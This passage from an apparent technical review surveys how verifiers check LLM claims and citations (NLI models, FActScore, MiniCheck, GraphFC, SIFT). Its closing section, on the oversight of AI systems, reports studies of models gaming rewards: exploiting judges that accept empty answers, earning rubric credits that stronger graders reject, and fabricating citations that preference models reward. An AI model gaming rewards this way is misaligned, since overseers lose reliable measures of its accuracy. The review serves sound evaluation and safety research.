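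Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. This is true of size alone, but reasoning models did better in their tests. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points on SciQ, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Prompting for reasoning didn't have the same benefit, since asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its loss from 49 points to 66. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34. Lee and colleagues tested only the grading of answers, so the size of the effect may differ when a verifier reads a whole passage.

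### Citations to passages the model didn't use

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model that writes the answer can also rely on memory and then attach a citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measure how often this happens:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
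3. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles. They discard the case if the question itself contains the value.
4. They ask the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from memory. They generally discard answers that contain neither.

For example, the researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire in the passages to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages. In another case, it followed the edit and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

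Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. These rates depend on the edit. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. An earlier version of the test left titles unedited, so a model could still read the true date there, which inflated Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 8.2% to 18.7%.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether an NLI verifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, they had 408 answers with citations, 35 from memory and 373 from the passages. The verifier scored how strongly the cited passage entailed each answer. They report the result as an AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which sums up performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the passages gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer from memory:

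AUROC = P(passage answer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

This verifier had an AUROC of 0.532, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it ranked about 6,900 of the 13,055 possible pairs correctly.

With only 35 answers from memory, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval runs from 0.415 to 0.646, so the verifier could be slightly useful or slightly worse than guessing, but it is very unlikely to be good. Three other NLI models also did poorly. Abbas and colleagues tested all four on the output of all six generators, using the best-matching passage instead of the cited one, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.415 to 0.650. They didn't try a large language model as the verifier.

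### Provenance and support

Provenance is where an answer came from, and support is whether the source backs it. They can come apart, as the Seljuk example shows:

| | Passages give 1037 | Passages give 1866 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers from memory | "1037", supported | "1037", unsupported |
| Model copies the passages | "1037", supported | "1866", supported but false |

In the first column, the answer and the passage are the same however the model arrived at the date. A verifier that checks support should accept the answer in either case, and it isn't failing if it can't tell the two cases apart.

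Abbas and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit their test, which belongs in the second column. The edit removed the original value from every passage, so, as they note themselves, an answer from memory must cite a passage that states something different. The cited passage contained the asserted value in 0 of the 35 memory cases, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages.

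In the edited passages, provenance and support nearly coincide, so a good check of support should have done well. On these figures, searching the cited passage for the asserted value would give an AUROC of about 0.98. The NLI verifier's poor result therefore shows that it failed at its own task of checking support. Such a search wouldn't reveal provenance in ordinary use, where the passage usually contains the true date.

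One possible reason is that the verifier missed the date because the names and the rest of the sentence matched, which would be a case of topical matching. Another is that it performed poorly on these texts in general. Its scores for answers from the passages averaged only 0.214 out of 1, so at most 43% of them can have reached 0.5, although the cited passage contained the value given in nearly all of them. The edits may also have made the passages harder to judge, since in some an eleventh-century ruler founds an empire in 1866. Scoring the same sentence twice against the same passage, once with each date, would show whether the date affects the verifier's score.

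A model may not use a fact even when it can recall it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without passages for 220 of the questions, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases.

### Telling memory from matching

Invented names can distinguish the two explanations, because they leave entity overlap unchanged but the model has no memorized facts about them. In this example, Trellby and Vonica are invented companies, and the last two columns show what a verifier would do if it relied only on memory or only on matching names.

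| Source | Claim | Correct verdict | Memory only | Matching only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google advertises on YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Trellby advertises on Vonica | Trellby owns Vonica | Reject | No basis to accept | Accept |
| YouTube bought Google | YouTube bought Google | Accept | Reject | Accept |

If a verifier accepts the first claim but rejects the second, memory is the likely cause. If it accepts both, something in the text misled it. The third row is for cases where memory has the opposite effect, as in the experiment with swapped references.

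Errors that remain after the names are changed may have causes other than matching names. GPT-3.5 still accepted 41% of the non-entailed hypotheses when type labels replaced the names. Many of those pairs are hard because the entailment holds only in reverse. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the other way round. McKenna and colleagues also found that models more readily accept a hypothesis whose wording is more common than the premise's. To measure the effect of matching names, a tester could change the names in the false claims but not in the sources. Any drop in acceptance would show how much the verifier had relied on the names being the same.

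The new names should be invented or rare, because verifiers also remember facts about famous ones. They should also be of the same type as the originals, since running a company and running software are different relations. Cheng and colleagues matched the types, then checked for leftover memory by asking whether the new hypotheses were true on their own. Only 0.89% still passed as known facts.

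## Methods that check the relation itself

Changing the names in a claim can show whether a verifier relies on memory or on matching names, but it doesn't improve the verifier. Several methods try to improve verifiers by making them compare relations as well as names. These methods catch errors that name matching misses, but most also introduce new errors.

### Comparing events role by role

Structured comparison turns both texts into records with a subject, a relation, an object and qualifiers such as time, and compares them field by field. The Halden sentence becomes (Halden Energy, bought, Norvik Wind, from Brandt Capital, in 2019). Claim B becomes (Norvik Wind, bought, Halden Energy, from Brandt Capital). The subjects and objects differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

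Unfortunately, the same comparison rejects claim A. Its record is (Brandt Capital, sold, Norvik Wind, to Halden Energy), which has a different subject and a different relation. QuCo-RAG's search for an exact phrase has the same weakness. The verifier has to know that "bought from" and "sold to" describe one kind of event from opposite sides. It can do this by replacing the grammatical positions with roles in the event:

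| Role | Source | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Sale | Sale | Sale | Lawsuit |
| Buyer | Halden Energy | Halden Energy | Norvik Wind | – |
| Seller | Brandt Capital | Brandt Capital | Brandt Capital | – |
| Company sold | Norvik Wind | Norvik Wind | Halden Energy | – |
| Year | 2019 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Claim A agrees with the source in every role it fills. It leaves out the year, but a claim doesn't have to include every detail in its source. Claim B has the wrong buyer and the wrong company sold, and claim C describes an event that the source doesn't report.

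The comparison depends on accurate records. If the extraction program wrongly links "it" in "After the sale it closed its Oslo office" to Halden, the verifier will accept the false claim that Halden closed the office, because the two records match.

An early version of this idea used grammar instead of events. In dependency-arc entailment, which Goyal and Durrett introduced in 2020, a parser links each word of the claim to the word it depends on. "Bought" gets one link to its subject and another to its object, and a classifier judges whether the source entails each link. A role reversal changes the links, so the method can in principle detect it and show where the error is. But a later version did poorly on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that this version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported claims and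 its accuracy on unsupported ones) of 64.9%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. That version had only 110 million parameters, so its size may explain the result as much as the method does.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking*, have a language model extract the records. Their system, GraphFC, writes a claim as triplets of subject, relation and object, with placeholders for anything the claim describes without naming. One claim amounts to saying that Christopher's daughter founded the college where his sister Kathleen was principal:

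- *x*₁, daughter of, Christopher
- *x*₁, founder of, *x*₂
- Kathleen, sister of, Christopher
- Kathleen, principal of, *x*₂

The evidence supports the claim if a single choice of entities for the placeholders makes every triplet in the claim match one in the evidence. GraphFC first checks triplets without placeholders, then uses triplets with one placeholder to identify the missing entity. Here *x*₁ is Elizabeth and *x*₂ is Somerville College. With these filled in, the remaining triplet is "Elizabeth founded Somerville College", but according to the evidence she founded St Hugh's College, so the claim fails. A verifier that checked "she founded the college" by itself might accept it, because she did found a college.

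Taken literally, the matching rule requires the claim and the evidence to have the same relation label. It would reject even the right founder, because the claim has "founder of" and the evidence has "founded by". GraphFC avoids this by having a language model do the matching, with the original text alongside the graph. The language model therefore still has to recognise that "bought from" and "sold to" describe the same event.

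The table compares three ways of using GPT-3.5 when it is given the annotators' evidence. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The HoVer columns group claims by the number of reasoning steps they require.

| Method | HoVer, two steps | HoVer, three steps | HoVer, four steps | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 73.5 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 73.3 |
| Split the claim into sentences | 72.7 | 66.3 | 60.9 | 81.6 |
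| GraphFC | 77.9 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 87.4 |

GraphFC helps most with complicated claims. On two-step claims it scored 77.9, only slightly higher than the 77.2 of an ordinary fine-tuned inference model. Scores fell when Huang and colleagues gave the system only the evidence graph, without the original text, so the extraction must lose useful information. The method also needs a capable model. When Mistral-7B handled every step, the score on two-step claims dropped to 65.8.

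### What splitting loses

FActScore, a 2023 metric for long texts, splits a text into atomic claims and checks each one separately, usually against Wikipedia. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give its definition:

FActScore = atomic claims that the source supports / all atomic claims in the text

Splitting helps when a longer claim contains a false detail. "Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind and closed its Oslo office" yields the atomic claim "Halden Energy closed its Oslo office", which a verifier can reject separately. But splitting can also remove the error. "Brandt Capital sold Norvik Wind after closing its Oslo office" becomes "Brandt Capital sold Norvik Wind" and "Brandt Capital closed its Oslo office". The source supports both atomic claims, and neither contains the false "after".

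Huang gives real examples of both kinds of error. One false claim, about the host of a documentary, dated the documentary to 2012, but it first aired in 2007. GPT-3.5 split the claim into "the host is a journalist" and "the host is a writer", dropped the year, and accepted the claim. A true claim said that the man who produced the album *Arabia Mountain* co-wrote a song that Lily Allen sang. Once the claim was split, its parts no longer showed who "the man" was, and GPT-3.5 rejected it.

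Even flawless splitting makes a verifier stricter. If it wrongly rejects a share *f* of supported atomic claims, and its mistakes are independent, then it rejects a supported claim with *k* parts at this rate:

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With *f* at 5% and four parts, the rate is 18.5%. The verifier will also reject more false claims, but sometimes only because it misjudged a true part.

In *MiniCheck*'s experiments, splitting barely helped. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, and the changes for seven smaller verifiers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. The cost rose by a factor of two to four.

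### True statements in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests the information lost when a text is split into atomic facts. In the paper's example, Mike was violent before he and Amy broke up and before she went out with John. The false account puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

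The benchmark starts from 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events. A program then shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in which each event follows the one before it. The amount of shuffling determines the difficulty:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

The easiest lies have 80–90% of the pairs in the wrong order and the hardest only 5–15%. Annotators checked 200 of the lies and found that nearly all kept the events intact while changing the overall meaning.

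The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is guessing.

| Evaluator | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text at once | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore cannot distinguish the true version from the false one, because both break down into the same facts. None of the existing evaluators averaged 65% or higher. This fits the results of Bai and colleagues, who found that the models they tested accepted reversed links between events more often than any other kind of error.

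DoveScore is Zheng's own method. It separates events from descriptions and adds a term for the order:

DoveScore = α × S_event × S_order + (1 − α) × S_description

S_event and S_description are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and α is the share of facts that are events. S_order is 1 minus the shuffle degree of the supported events. In the Halden claim with the false "after", the source supports both events, but the claim reverses their order. They are the only pair, so S_order and DoveScore are both 0, whereas FActScore is 1.

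Much of the rise from 50.45% to 65.25% reflects a weak baseline, a metric that ignores order. The same language model reached 64.23% when it read the whole text without any splitting, so DoveScore adds only one point on average, and it did slightly worse on the hardest lies. This may be because a small shuffle barely changes the score. Ten events form 45 pairs, and one of the hardest lies has only three to six pairs in the wrong order, so it loses at most 13% of its event score. The model that sorts the events could easily make errors of that size. Zheng and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini and open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better with or without DoveScore.

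### One name, two people

Sometimes a claim and a source use the same name for different people. Llama 2 generated a biography of Dick Hanley with a birth year of 1936 and a death year of 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Every statement in the biography agrees with one page or the other, so its FActScore is 100%, although no such man existed.

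Chiang and Lee fix this with a version called D-FActScore. It groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies of people with shared names:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
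| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama fell from second place to last because it often merged several people into one. The names were deliberately ambiguous, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary text. An automatic version of D-FActScore detected only about half of Llama's drop. Neither version checks other links between facts, such as the one in Chiang and Lee's example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

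Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, add the missing context to each atomic claim. If a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, the atomic claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" can match a page about another Ann Jansson. Changing the claim to "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" makes that match less likely.

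A molecular fact must identify its subject and event uniquely. Of the wordings that do so, it should use the one that the most documents would support. Adding Jansson's date of birth and club would break the second rule, since few pages that mention her give both. Too much context causes false alarms. For example, "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten as a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" *compilation* album, so a source that gives the date without calling the album a compilation no longer supports it. In an experiment with artificial evidence, such unnecessary additions affected 1.7% of claims under one rewriting method and 9.6% under another.

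To test molecular facts, Gunjal and Durrett took 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies and checked each against the pages of everyone who shared the subject's name. With atomic claims, 16.2% of all cases were supported claims that the verifier matched to more than one person. Molecular facts reduced this to 9.2%, so the added context helps the verifier find the right person.

### Training on missing evidence

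MiniCheck takes a different approach and trains a small model on hard negatives, unsupported examples that closely resemble supported ones. One of its two methods for making them starts with a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which therefore supports the claim.
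4. GPT-4 writes a second document that leaves out one sentence. If a further check finds that the remaining information no longer supports the atomic claim, the pair becomes an unsupported example.

For example, the claim that Halden Energy owns a wind farm near Bergen might rest on two sentences, "Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind" and "Norvik Wind owns a wind farm near Bergen". Without the first sentence, the document may still mention both Halden and the wind farm, but nothing links them.

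The other method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage, a program deletes one sentence of the passage at a time, and an automatic check tests which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the main model also trained on 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI.

This procedure should teach a model to notice a missing link, which it must do to reject claim C. It is less clear whether the procedure helps with claim B, since no step reverses roles or substitutes a different relation. VitaminC's edited evidence comes closer to doing so because it states a contrary fact.

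A 770-million-parameter model trained this way reached 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 70.4% for the best earlier small verifier and 75.3% for GPT-4. It checked the benchmark's 13,000 examples for $0.24, while GPT-4 cost $107.

MiniCheck remains competitive on LLM-AggreFact but doesn't transfer reliably to other datasets. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, just below the 78.1% of a 1-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning. On SciFact, MiniCheck scores 50.0%, no better than giving every claim the same verdict, while the smaller model scores 64.7%. Bai and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.4 for MiniCheck on six of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, compared with about 84 for their own verifier, whose training examples did include wrong predicates and swapped entities.

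### Checking the evidence against the whole claim

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, try to keep the benefits of splitting without losing what joins the parts. Their system, SIFT, works in three steps:

1. A language model divides the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and copies out the evidence for or against each part.
2. It combines the parts into a provisional verdict.
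3. It returns to the evidence with the whole claim and looks for a passage that supports or contradicts it. A supporting passage turns a rejection into an acceptance, and a contradicting one does the reverse. Otherwise the provisional verdict stands.

With claim B, the separate parts may all seem supported because the source mentions Norvik, Halden, Brandt and a purchase. Step 3 can correct this if the model identifies Halden as the buyer. Claim C is harder to correct because the source neither supports nor contradicts a lawsuit. If the model accepted the claim in step 2, nothing in step 3 reverses that.

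Dey and Collomosse also measure whether the evidence that a system cites really supports the claims it accepts. They call this the warranted supports proportion (WSP):

WSP = accepted claims that the cited evidence entails, according to an NLI model / all accepted claims

The table shows accuracy and WSP on FEVER for direct prompting, for splitting without step 3, and for SIFT.

| Model | Accuracy: direct / split / SIFT | WSP: direct / split / SIFT |
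|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% / 64.6% / 84.5% | 68.7% / 56.1% / 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% / 69.0% / 74.7% | 47.8% / 59.5% / 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% / 61.1% / 78.7% | 49.7% / 50.5% / 59.3% |

Checking the whole claim recovers much, but not all, of the accuracy lost by splitting it. Across four datasets and three models, SIFT had a higher WSP than direct prompting in 11 of 12 comparisons, but higher accuracy in only 4.

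WSP depends on an NLI model, which may itself treat shared words as entailment. On FEVER and SciFact, where each claim came with the annotators' evidence, the NLI model confirmed 79% of SIFT's correct acceptances and only 5.6% of its wrong ones. The model distinguished the two well, but FEVER resembles its training data, and neither dataset has many role reversals. Recomputing WSP with MiniCheck gave similar rankings of the systems.

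A final stage can use NLI scores to overrule SIFT's verdicts. It raised WSP in 10 of 12 comparisons and accuracy in 9. Most of the improvement came from rejecting claims whose support SIFT had pieced together from documents about different events. Errors involving wrong entities and predicates persisted because a later stage can't supply evidence that the extraction step didn't select.

### Penalising shared words

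Since NLI models are biased towards word overlap, one could lower their scores when two texts share many words. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, do this in PrimeFacts, a collection of evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles. Language models rewrite sentences from the articles so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. A score then measures the quality of each rewrite *p* of an original sentence *s*:

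score = E(p, s) × (1 − O(p, s))

E is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the rewrite entails the original. O is the share of the rewrite's words that also appear in the original. A sentence copied word for word has an O of 1 and scores 0, however high E is.

The penalty separates copies from real rewrites. Qwen3-14B's rewrites had an average E of 0.91 but an average score of 0.03, because they changed very little. Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites had a lower average E, 0.67, but a higher average score, 0.21.

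The formula isn't suitable for verifying claims, though. Claim B has a word overlap of 8/8 with the Halden sentence, so it would correctly score 0, but the true claim "Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind from Brandt Capital" would also score 0. Claim A could score at most 0.25. Product-of-experts training is a better response to the bias because it discourages the model from relying on overlap without penalising every claim that has it.

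The score is also weak for its intended purpose because it can reward invented details. It measures whether the rewrite entails the original, so an invented detail doesn't lower E, and the new words it adds reduce the penalty. Given "After the sale it closed its Oslo office", a rewrite that names Halden and one that names Brandt have the same word overlap, and an NLI model given only this sentence can't identify the correct one. Sahitaj and colleagues found no factual errors in 200 manually checked rewrites and extracts, but those came from their strongest model.

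The paper's measured gains come from the rewriting, not the penalty. With Llama 3.3 70B, rewriting raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result) in the search for evidence from 0.43 to 0.59. Macro-F1 for judging claims true or false rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

### Fewer false acceptances at the same false alarm rate

Like a stricter prompt, a method can reduce false acceptances simply by rejecting more claims. A drop in false acceptances shows better relation checking only if the method doesn't also reject more supported claims. The simplest test is to adjust each verifier's cut-off until the false alarm rates are equal, then compare the false acceptance rates. None of the main comparisons above does this, but some include enough information for a rough answer.

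The two error rates for molecular facts can be calculated from the published accuracies and error counts. A false alarm here means the verifier found no support on any namesake's page for a claim that humans marked as supported.

| Form of the claim | False acceptance | False alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 78% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Atomic with context, simple prompt | 66% | 5% | 1.3 |
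| Atomic with context, cautious prompt | 68% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Molecular | 61% | 6% | 1.3 |

Molecular facts reduced false acceptances by 16 points, but sensitivity hardly changed, so most of that reduction seems to come from greater strictness. The sample has only about 116 unsupported claims, too few to rule out a small improvement in sensitivity. The verifier also relied on the right person's page more often, which is Gunjal and Durrett's stronger result.

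SIFT appears to fail the test on FEVER and SciFact. It accepted 2,036 claims, 76% of them supported, while direct prompting accepted 1,667, 88% of them supported. SIFT therefore made about 290 more false acceptances than direct prompting (about 490 versus 200), but only about 80 more correct ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to SIFT because the count for direct prompting leaves out some Llama verdicts that cited no usable evidence. Using the NLI model as a filter would cut SIFT's false acceptances to about 27 but also discard a fifth of the correct ones. Dey and Collomosse don't report how direct prompting would do if it were equally strict.

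DoveScore's AUROC is one point higher than that of the same model reading the whole text. Greater strictness can't explain this lead, because AUROC covers all possible cut-offs, but a lead that small could still be chance.

MiniCheck has the best case. Its balanced accuracy can be written in terms of the two error rates:

balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ × (false acceptance rate + false alarm rate)

The rise in balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 74.7% means that the sum of the two error rates fell by 8.6 points. *MiniCheck* reports similar results when each verifier gets its own cut-off for each dataset, so a lucky cut-off is unlikely to explain the rise. But the sum doesn't show which rate fell, and as *GauntletScore* (2026) points out, two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy and make different errors.

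GraphFC's macro-F1 scores can't be converted into the two rates. Its lead on complex claims is large, but GPT-3.5 might have done badly under direct prompting because it gave one verdict too often, which a different cut-off could partly correct.

None of these studies appears to report separate results for role reversals. The same test would work for reversals, with true paraphrases like claim A as the supported claims and reversals like claim B as the unsupported ones.

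## Effects on the oversight of AI systems

The people responsible for an AI system can't read the source behind every sentence it writes, so they often rely on a verifier. It can stand between them and the system in four places, and a false acceptance does different damage in each:

- As a filter on answers, it lets an unsupported claim reach the user.
- As a judge in an evaluation, it makes a system look more accurate than it is.
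- As a reward in training, it can teach a model to repeat the error.
- As a citation check on a research agent's report, it vouches for a source that doesn't support the sentence.

### A filter on citations

Suppose a law firm runs 1,000 citations through a filter, and 50 of them don't support the point they are cited for. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 59.8% of the wrong pages and raised false alarms on 13.1% of the valid citations. At those rates:

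caught = 50 × 0.598 ≈ 30

missed = 50 − 30 ≈ 20

false alarms = 950 × 0.131 ≈ 124

share of flags that are right = 30 / (30 + 124) ≈ 19%

A reviewer would have to open about 154 flagged citations to find 30 unsupported ones, and the filter would miss another 20. The filter still helps, because only 2.4% of the citations that pass are unsupported, compared with 5% of the whole set.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of citations that are bad to begin with.

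| Unsupported per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unsupported among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 130 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 124 | 19% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 105 | 53% | 10.4% |
| 500 | 299 | 201 | 66 | 82% | 31.6% |

At these error rates, most flags are right only if more than about 18% of the citations are bad. When bad citations are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on false alarms and may start to dismiss the flags. The flags are reliable when bad citations are common, but many of those citations still go unflagged.

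In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that newer models no longer consistently produce fewer hallucinated citations. GPT-5.1 produced significantly more than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

The calculation assumes that all 50 bad citations point to the wrong page of the right case. A realistic set would also include citations to unrelated cases, which the model nearly always catches, so the filter would do better. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt, caught 51.5% of wrong pages with 5.1% false alarms. On the same 1,000 citations, it would miss about 24 bad ones instead of 20 but raise only 74 flags, 35% of them correct, so a firm with little time for review might well prefer it.

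The citations that pass automated checks may also be the most likely to reassure a person. Verma reproduces an error from a real court filing, which attributes to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* a statement that counsel's duty to supervise is "nondelegable". The case exists, the citation is correct and the idea is close to principles discussed in the *Zubulake* decisions, but the quotation isn't in the opinion. A reviewer who only looks up the case will find a real decision on the right subject. A genuine quotation could be more reassuring, even if the surrounding passage makes a different point. The effect on reviewers is an inference from how people check citations, since Verma tested models and not human reviewers.

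### Scores in evaluations

An evaluator may use the same verifier to estimate how often a system cites sources that don't support it. If π is the true share of unsupported citations, the verifier will report

measured share = 0.598π + 0.131(1 − π)

A system with 1% unsupported citations would score 13.6%, and one with 10% would score 17.8%, so a tenfold difference in reliability would look like a difference of about a third. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for π, but only if those rates are the same for every system, which they may not be. A verifier that catches invented names but misses reversed roles would make a system that mostly reverses roles look better than one that mostly invents names, even if both were wrong equally often.

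An evaluator is less reliable if it never opens the sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model preferred the output of post-trained models (those trained further after initially learning from text) over that of base models 86% of the time, largely because post-trained models cited more. But post-training had also raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", because models that simply follow instructions to cite sources could produce the same pattern. The study tests whether cited works exist, so it does not directly address real sources cited for a relation they do not support.

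### How a model learns what a verifier accepts

Most of the training studies below use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the verifier scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An error can therefore spread only if the policy already produces it sometimes and the verifier rewards it.

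Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions into a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven language-model judges, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model almost never wrote such answers before training, so the researchers planted 14 flawed patterns in its fine-tuning data at different rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Testing a verifier on altered claims is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of training, because a developer also needs to know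 how often the model makes the error.

For relational errors, that share isn't negligible. In Kochelka's study, small models reversed a relation in about 3% of their outputs. If a verifier accepted half of those, a training step with 256 answers would reward about four reversals. In Lyu's main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold. But that threshold comes from meaningless answers to mathematics problems and may be quite different for plausible false claims.

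The harm may also be limited, because a reward reinforces an error only if it is higher than the average for the group, which usually includes correct answers. Entity overlap gives the same score to the true paraphrase and the Halden claim that reverses the roles, so training on it would not push the policy towards either, though it would also fail to correct reversals. Word overlap is more dangerous because it scores the reversal higher than the paraphrase, so training on it would favour the false claim.

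Questions that the source can't answer are a likely exception. If a model is asked who bought Halden Energy and correctly replies that the article doesn't say, it may get no reward, while the verifier accepts the claim that Norvik Wind bought it. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, where few other answers in the group earn a reward. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.5 if it is one of six.

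### When a judge's errors do harm

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and those marks served as the training reward. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers but had no effect on training. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that all three panel models rejected.

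| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The model later lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits but did not eliminate them.

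The two judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. In 33% of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In another 21%, the judge had checked only that the answer was on the right topic. These failures resemble incomplete checking and topical matching in fact verification, but the judges were deciding whether an answer met a criterion, not whether a source supported a claim. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test swapped entities or relations, and they derived their error categories from GPT-5.4's descriptions of the errors.

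A better judge also didn't guarantee better answers. The panel's models preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, and the gain in completeness evidently counted for more under the rubric than the loss of correctness.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), reports a case in which a language-model judge did no measurable harm. The task was to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action, by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. A program can identify those features exactly, which makes it a more reliable standard of truth than a panel of models. Arunkumar and colleagues could therefore train a 4-billion-parameter model on a flawed reward and still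 know the true quality of every explanation.

Each verifier's selection error, measured before training, is the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check (two runs) | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language-model judge, Claude Haiku | 0.090 | 0.865 |
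| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? (two runs) | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Is the decision stated correctly? | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The judge often scored explanations too high or too low, but it usually ranked better ones above worse ones. GRPO-style training depends mostly on that ranking, so the model improved about as much as it did with the exact check. The reward in the third row couldn't detect padding, and the model learned to name more and more features whether or not they mattered. The reward in the last row soon gave every explanation the maximum score, so the model learned nothing from most training steps.

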